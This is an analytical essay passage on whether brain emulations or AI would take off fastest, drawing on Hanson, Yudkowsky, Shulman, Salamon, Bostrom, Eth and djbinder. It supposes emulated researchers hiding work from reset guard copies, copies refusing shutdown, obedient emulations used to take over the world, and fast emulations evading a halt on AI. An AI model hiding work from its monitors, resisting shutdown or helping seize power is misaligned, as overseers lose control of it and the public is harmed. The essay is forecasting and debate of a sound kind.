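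This is a serious problem for copies doing research, but a guard reset to last month's state can still do the job. The project might therefore let its researchers keep learning and have frequently reset copies guard them. The guards could enforce secrecy, though they might not understand the research well enough to notice a clever researcher hiding something, and the researchers' aims would still drift. It seems the project could keep its work secret for a few months this way, but keeping millions of researchers united over many subjective years would be much harder.

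Shulman also argued that Hanson's peaceful economy would itself need very obedient emulations. Suppose a data centre runs millions of copies of Alice, a programmer who specialises in one language, and a new language makes her skills obsolete. Her copies can no longer pay for their hardware, so its owner is entitled to shut them all down. If they refuse, biological owners won't keep their property for long. If they submit, Shulman says, a project could use such obedient emulations to take over the world.

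Hanson thinks contracts can solve this. Before being copied, an emulation could agree that each copy starts with certain resources and ends when it can no longer pay to live. He compares this with farmers, who for centuries mostly respected property rights even though they faced starvation if their land produced too little. Accepting such a deal requires much less devotion than fighting for a cause, so Shulman's two cases don't cover every possibility. But millions of copies that think alike could lose their livelihoods on the same day, which rarely happened to farmers.

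### Whether owning the researchers is an advantage

Cohesion would matter less if the leader gained nothing from using its own emulations for research, and Hanson came close to arguing this. He wrote that having money doesn't make a project better at finding ways to get more, and that anyone else with money can also invest in research. A project that uses its own emulated engineer gives up whatever other firms would pay for her. It could instead rent her out, hire an equally good human engineer with the proceeds, and get the same research. Hanson added that if supplying yourself at cost were a great advantage, firms would join large cooperatives and buy everything from one another. Conglomerates, however, usually do better when they split into smaller firms.

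The argument works for one engineer but not for a million. Perhaps only a few thousand people know how to improve emulations, so the project couldn't use the rent from a million copies to hire a million human replacements. Shulman similarly wrote that a project that alone knows a cheap design gets a far higher return on research spending than anyone else can. The leading project would also have to make sure that competitors didn't rent the engineer's copies to improve their own emulations.

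Miller defended part of Hanson's position, arguing that a rival that expects to make a profit eventually can borrow as much as it needs, so the leader's income alone doesn't put the rival behind. That is true of money, but the rival also needs time and expertise. Shulman also saw a problem with lending to the leader, because if the project succeeded on the scale he imagined, its creditors could no longer enforce repayment in court and would have to trust it to repay them.

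Selling emulations would bring in money quickly but might end the monopoly, since buyers could study or steal the design. Yudkowsky noted that many software companies avoid this problem by keeping their source code private and selling services. An emulation project could do the same, earning revenue while keeping its researchers to itself. The advantage would last until a second project had cheap emulations. Anyone with enough money could then buy emulated research, and Hanson's accounting would apply.

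Yudkowsky said during the debate that "any sufficiently slow FOOM is indistinguishable from an investment opportunity." Hanson agreed, and took this to mean that most cases of rapid improvement would be ordinary investments, so anyone predicting an exception had to give reasons. For emulation, the best reason would be a lead long enough for the copies to make large savings before anyone else had copies. With a million copies and *r* at 1, the first tenfold saving would take about 12 weeks, well within Hanson's year. With 10,000 copies it would take 23 years, and rivals would catch up long before then.

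### Whether an AI's lead would spread

Yudkowsky gave a different reason why an AI might leave everyone behind. Even if several AIs traded improvements with one another, he argued, people couldn't use them, because a person can't install a better cortical algorithm or faster neurons. He also argued that any technology advanced enough to upgrade a human brain this way could build a much better mind from scratch for the same cost.

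Hanson asked why one AI's discoveries wouldn't soon spread to other AIs, and why an AI that had them would go to war instead of trading. Yudkowsky's claim about people still seems right. But whether one project wins depends on how far apart the projects are, and a company that has fallen behind can upgrade its AI, though not its staff.

Hanson listed factors that let one competitor dominate, such as unequal resources and dependence on a few crucial design choices. Yudkowsky added differences in structure, because competitors with very different designs have less use for each other's discoveries. But so far the leading AI companies have trained broadly similar neural networks, so one that learns of a better training procedure can usually apply it to its own models.

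Release dates suggest that AI companies have followed one another closely. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and competitors had models of about the same standard roughly a year later. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and kept most details of the method private. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had similar results in mathematics and programming, and published its weights and a description of its training. Neither gap was longer than the year Hanson allowed for emulations. But companies choose when to release a model, so the dates don't show how far ahead a company's unreleased models may be. Both examples also come from a period when people still did most of the research.

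An AI model is also easier to steal than an emulation would be. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up a terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about 13 minutes. An emulation would take over 18 days, at djbinder's estimate of 2 petabytes. Competitors can also learn from a model without stealing it, by training their own models on its answers, which is called distillation. Distillation would probably work less well on an emulation, and a stolen emulation of a loyal person might refuse to work for the thief.

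Some improvements to emulation, such as a simpler model of a neuron, should work in any human brain, so they would spread between projects as easily as AI methods do. But changes that suit only one person's brain would not help a rival who had scanned somebody else. Shulman notes that the more improvements are specific to one brain, the more the advantage of one group of copies accumulates. In this respect emulations could end up further apart than AI systems, even though all human brains have the same basic architecture.

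If AI systems take over research completely, past gaps between competitors may be a poor guide to future advantages. Suppose two companies follow the growth rule with *r* at 2, and each takes 12 months to double its efficiency for the first time. One starts four months after the other, and no advances leak between them. A year after the leader starts, it is 1.3 times as efficient as its rival. After three years it is 3.3 times as efficient, and after 40 months, close to the point where the formula breaks down, it is 26 times as efficient, although the rival is still only four months behind. The same would be true of two emulation projects. With *r* at 1 or below, the leader's relative advantage would stay the same or shrink.

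## Emulated researchers building a different kind of AI

Emulated researchers could design an AI system that isn't a copy of a brain, as AI researchers do now, instead of working on emulation. They wouldn't need to understand their own minds to do this, and the AI, unlike an emulation, could have a training procedure that its developers can revise. If the AI then built better successors, emulation could lead to a hard takeoff without any change in the emulated minds.

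### A century of study in eight hours

In the debate that Hanson and Yudkowsky collected, Hanson expected an emulation economy to look for better ways of organising minds. Judging from his own experience in AI, he thought the easy improvements would come first and the rest would be very hard. Shulman asked where "hand-coded AI", which programmers write instead of copying from a brain, fit into this picture. He imagined an emulation that studies the relevant work for a hundred subjective years in eight hours, then splits into a million copies, each running at a thousand times human speed. He asked whether they could really fail to build a superhuman AI within a calendar month, and repeated the question for a million, a billion and a trillion copies of the mathematician John von Neumann. The copies would also have working emulations to experiment on, and could use what they learned about human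 minds in the AI's design.

Hanson replied that his scenario assumed emulation without other forms of machine intelligence, and left the alternatives for other posts. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) explains that this scenario requires emulation to arrive long before AGI otherwise would. Emulation would then have to become cheaper than human labour in most jobs, and the economy would have to stabilise, before anyone built AGI. The emulations themselves might be trying to build it meanwhile.

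Shulman's numbers are hard to dispute if AI design is mostly thinking. In one month, a million copies running at a thousand times human speed would do about 83 million researcher-years of work, which would take 5,000 people more than 16,000 years. Even if most of the copies duplicated one another's work, they would do far more thinking about AI than people have done so far.

But the hardware for this doesn't exist. In the April 2026 memo on the cost of an emulation, djbinder estimates that the world's AI computing will equal about 40 million H100s at the end of 2026. That could run about 2,000 emulations at up to five times human speed. In a month they would do about 830 researcher-years of work, and Shulman assumed 100,000 times that amount.

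Researchers now train their most capable AI systems instead of hand-coding them. An AI that needed a three-month training run couldn't be ready within Shulman's month, however fast its designers thought. Running the emulated designers would also leave less hardware for training, because a chip can't do both at once.

Faster chips wouldn't shorten the wait in the designers' subjective time. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon points out that emulations speed up along with the computers they run on, so to them computers never seem to get faster. Salamon counts this as an advantage because it would help emulations keep track of the AI programs they were experimenting with. But it also means better hardware wouldn't give an emulated researcher more experiments per subjective year. So Shulman's month is plausible only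 for an AI that depends mainly on new ideas and little on long training runs.

### The second transition

Salamon argues that emulation is "not a stable state". If human researchers can design AGI, emulated ones can do it faster, so a world with emulations ends up with AGI unless research somehow stops for good. This seems right, but we can't infer from it how long the emulation stage would last. A few thousand emulations at five times human speed would hardly bring AGI forward, while millions of very fast ones might bring it forward by decades.

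The owners of the emulations might also delay building the AI. Salamon imagines an arms race in which the leader is four years ahead, as the United States was with the atomic bomb. If its emulations run at a thousand times human speed, they have 4,000 subjective years to design safety measures before the rival catches up. Even at five times human speed, they would have 20 years. Using the time this way would postpone the AI's takeoff but would not necessarily make it slower once it began.

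In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls the step from emulation to AI a second transition, because he considers AI ultimately the more powerful form of machine intelligence. According to Eth, Bostrom therefore leans towards developing AI first, so that people would face one dangerous transition rather than the arrival of emulation and then of AI. Eth agrees that the later shift to AI would probably be the riskier of the two, but would still prefer emulation first, since emulations of able and ethical people might design AI more safely than biological people could.

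Eth also expects AI to take off much faster than emulations, because the brain's messy architecture would limit how quickly anyone could improve it. He adds that the world already contains seven billion human-level minds and none has taken over. That is only partly reassuring, because people can't copy themselves or run at five times normal speed.

Bostrom is less sure that emulations would take off more slowly, but suggests two possible reasons. Emulations use computing power less efficiently than AI can, so there might be less spare hardware when they arrive. An AI might also be able to use all the available computing power to form a single giant intellect, whereas emulations would surpass people only in speed and numbers. If so, the first transition would produce more and faster minds, and only the second would produce minds of much higher quality.

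The transition to emulations could also make the later transition to AGI more sudden. By the time emulated researchers had built AGI, emulations might occupy much of the world's computing hardware. According to djbinder, the 20,000 H100s that run one emulation could run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a present-day frontier model, or about 200 if the models of 2028 to 2030 need 100 chips each. Replacing 2,000 emulations would then make room for at least 400,000 AI workers and perhaps several million. The hardware's owners could switch as soon as the AI was good enough, without waiting for new chips.

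### Whether the emulation or its product takes off

Whether this route counts as a hard takeoff of an emulated mind depends on what we ask.

| Question | Answer if emulated researchers build an AI that takes off |
|---|---|
| Does the emulated mind itself rise far above human level? | No. It is as able as it was before. |
| Does creating emulations lead to minds far above human level within months? | Possibly, if the emulations are fast and numerous and the AI needs few long experiments. |
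| Would the takeoff have failed to happen without emulations? | Only if people and ordinary AI systems could not have built the same AI. |

The strict answer in the first row seems the natural one, because if a biological team built an AI that took off, nobody would say the team had taken off.

But today's AI systems only help to train their successors, and people still call this self-improvement. There is a reason to count a successor for an AI and not for an emulation. An AI that trains a better AI produces something of its own kind, which can revise the same training procedure to produce the next one. The AI that an emulation designs is a different kind of thing from the emulation. Once it can do the emulated researcher's job, she no longer takes part, and further improvement takes place entirely among AI systems.

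Yudkowsky thought that modifying a brain would take superhuman intelligence, which the new AI would have. The AI could later redesign the emulated researcher who had helped to build it, and her intelligence might then rise far above the human level. Her takeoff would come after the AI's and depend on it. The AI could do the same for any biological person who agreed to a brain scan, so having started as an emulation would give her no lasting advantage.

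### Brain-inspired AI on the way to emulation

Humans might be able to build a different kind of AI before emulated researchers exist. Eth compares three paths to human-level machines: devising algorithms from scratch, borrowing important features of the brain's design without copying any particular brain (neuromorphic AI), and emulation. The last two both need neuroscience and computing power, but in different forms. Emulation needs a great deal of detail about the brain and the hardware to run the emulation. Neuromorphic AI needs a better understanding of the brain's principles, and its developers can write their own algorithm where they don't know how the brain does something.

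Neuromorphic AI could arrive before emulation because it doesn't need the missing parts. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom writes that attempts at emulation would probably "spill over into neuromorphic AI" before they produced even a distorted human-like mind. *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, a set of notes on Bostrom's book, quotes him as thinking it fairly likely that AI would arrive first for this reason, even if emulation research moved quickly.

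Suppose an emulation project discovers the rule by which synapses in the cortex change as a person learns, but can't yet emulate anyone because it can't trace the wiring of a whole brain or model its hormones. An AI company that heard about the rule could try it in a neural network the next day. If the rule worked, the company would have an AI that learned somewhat as people do and a training procedure that engineers could revise. It would have avoided the main obstacle to redesigning an emulation.

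The project might build such an AI without intending to. If its scientists couldn't measure how some part of the brain learns, they might be tempted to use machine learning to train a substitute until the whole system performed well. This training would favor a substitute that made the system capable, whether or not it worked like the original. The result might resemble the scanned person for half a minute, then diverge as the substitute kept learning in its own way. A project could keep all this from AI companies only by working in secret for many years, which would be difficult in a field that depends on so many kinds of specialist.

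Eth thinks neuromorphic AI and emulation might arrive fairly close together because they have so much in common. But he argues that emulation will probably require large-scale recordings of what happens inside synapses in a living brain, which only nanoscale probes could provide. Nobody has built such probes, and neuromorphic AI might not need them. Eth disagrees on this point with Sandberg and Bostrom, who proposed in 2008 that destructive scans and laboratory experiments on neurons would be enough. He wants to speed up work on probes so that emulation has a better chance of overtaking neuromorphic AI. Salamon is less certain that anyone could bring this about, because advances in hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience would also speed up brain-like AI, and nobody knows which path would gain more.

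The history of AI suggests that neuroscience has had only a small effect on the field so far. In a memo, Djbinder lists 20 major innovations in deep learning and finds a strong influence from neuroscience in only two, the original idea of neural networks and the convolutional networks used for images. Five others have a weak connection, and the remaining 13 have none, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Djbinder uses this count and spending figures to estimate that $100 million for emulation research would bring AGI forward by about a day.

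That estimate comes from an appendix that Claude drafted, and the ratings are judgement calls. The record also covers a period in which neuroscientists didn't know the brain's learning rules, and a project close to success would know them. Djbinder considers the possibility that AI research gets stuck on a problem that only neuroscience can solve, and tries assuming a 20% chance per decade of a discovery worth five years of progress, which Djbinder calls generous. So emulation research could contribute almost nothing to AI now and still contribute a lot shortly before it succeeds.

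### Why AGI would probably arrive first

AI developers may build AGI before anyone emulates a human brain, without any help from neuroscience. Djbinder expects AGI within 20 years and probably within five to ten, while even optimistic estimates put the first human emulation in the late 2040s. Fewer than 500 people work specifically on brain emulation. If these forecasts are right, AI systems will help to build emulations, which reverses the order in Shulman's challenge.

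Even superintelligent AI would need time for this. It could trace neurons in the images and plan experiments almost immediately, but it would still have to handle tissue. The memo sets out three steps:

| Step | Time needed | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Work out how neurons change with experience | 3 to 12 months | Lab-grown neurons take one to three months to mature before each round of experiments, and the work needs two to four rounds. |
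| Test the method on a mouse | 2 to 4 months | Scientists have to scan at least one mouse brain, run the emulation and compare its behaviour with a real animal's. |
| Scan and reconstruct a human brain | 2 to 4 months | Preparing the tissue alone takes several weeks. |

The steps mostly have to happen one after another, because a test on a mouse means little until the learning rules are roughly right, and a failed human scan can't be repeated on the same brain. Together, they take between 7 and 20 months. The memo gives about six months as the very optimistic case and more than a year as more realistic. A cautious project might also try the method on monkeys.

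The third step looks especially optimistic. In the cheapest method that djbinder considers, technicians cut the brain into 1.2 million small blocks and swell each one with a gel, so that the synapses are visible under light microscopes. Scanning all the blocks in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes, each with the speed of one existing design and the resolution of another. Finishing in two to four months would take 48,000 to 96,000. Manufacturers now produce a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year. The schedule depends on factories being able to build the rest during the first two steps, so a year after AGI is closer to a minimum than to a forecast.

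Djbinder doubts that a superintelligence would think of a quicker way to read a brain, because any method has to extract petabytes of detail from 1,200 cubic centimetres of tissue, and no known signal could carry that much out of a living brain without damaging it. Djbinder concedes in the memo that this is a first impression, not the result of a long search.

This timing matters most if AI takes off quickly. In a hard takeoff, AI systems would be far above human level within months of AGI, before the first emulation ran, and human-level researchers would no longer be useful. If AI improved more gradually, emulated researchers might arrive while AI systems were still roughly as able as people, and would then have to compete with those systems on cost.

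### Competing with AI researchers

Emulations would start this competition far behind, since each needs as much hardware as hundreds or thousands of AI workers. Djbinder doesn't expect them to catch up. The brain evolved under tight limits on energy and materials, its learning rules had to work with the available chemistry, and much of it has nothing to do with abstract thought. A faithful copy has to reproduce all of this.

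It may still be possible to reduce the computation a great deal. Djbinder cites an estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that matching the brain's abilities might take about 10^15 operations a second, roughly a thousandth of what an emulation needs even after the memo's shortcuts. But to reduce it that much, engineers would probably have to replace the brain's circuits with more efficient ones that do the same job. They would then be building neuromorphic AI, and would have little reason to keep the parts that made the emulation a particular person.

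An exception might arise if AI systems became good enough to help with scanning but still lacked the judgement of the best researchers. A company can't hire a second copy of its best scientist, but emulation would provide one. At djbinder's prices, running the copy around the clock at five times human speed would cost about $350 million a year, or $70 million per subjective year. A company might pay that for a handful of people whose decisions guided thousands of AI workers. They would speed up the AI loop only while the AI systems still lacked this judgement.

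### How the order could reverse

Emulation could come first if governments halted AI development for long enough. A halt that began before AGI would have to last for decades. If it had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 36% chance of lasting 20 years. If the yearly chance of collapse were 2%, its chance of lasting 20 years would be 67%.

A halt that began just after AGI could be much shorter, because existing AI systems could help build emulations while nobody trained anything more powerful. Djbinder assumes this would take 12 months. A halt with a constant risk of collapse and an expected length of 12 months would have a 37% chance of lasting that long. Djbinder's rough guess is that there is about a 10% chance that world politics would allow such a halt, assuming emulations would be useful for safety.

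Either kind of halt would have to apply to emulated researchers too, or they could build the forbidden AI. Enforcement would get harder as they got faster, since researchers running at a thousand times human speed would have 83 subjective years between monthly inspections.

Much more money could also change whether emulation or AGI comes first. Djbinder thinks that spending hundreds of billions of dollars, the scale of AI investment, would bring emulation forward considerably, but doesn't expect anyone to spend that much before AGI. The field is so small that it would need years to hire and train enough people to use even one billion dollars.

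Finally, AI research might stall without being banned. Emulated researchers would then be allowed to take it up, but the stall would be a sign that AGI was very hard to build. Suppose 100,000 people had worked on it for 40 more years without success, a total of four million researcher-years. Shulman's million fast copies would do 20 times as much work in a month, and might well succeed if the problem needed thought more than experiments. The 2,000 emulations that the world's AI chips could run in 2026 would take 400 years to match the work people had already done.
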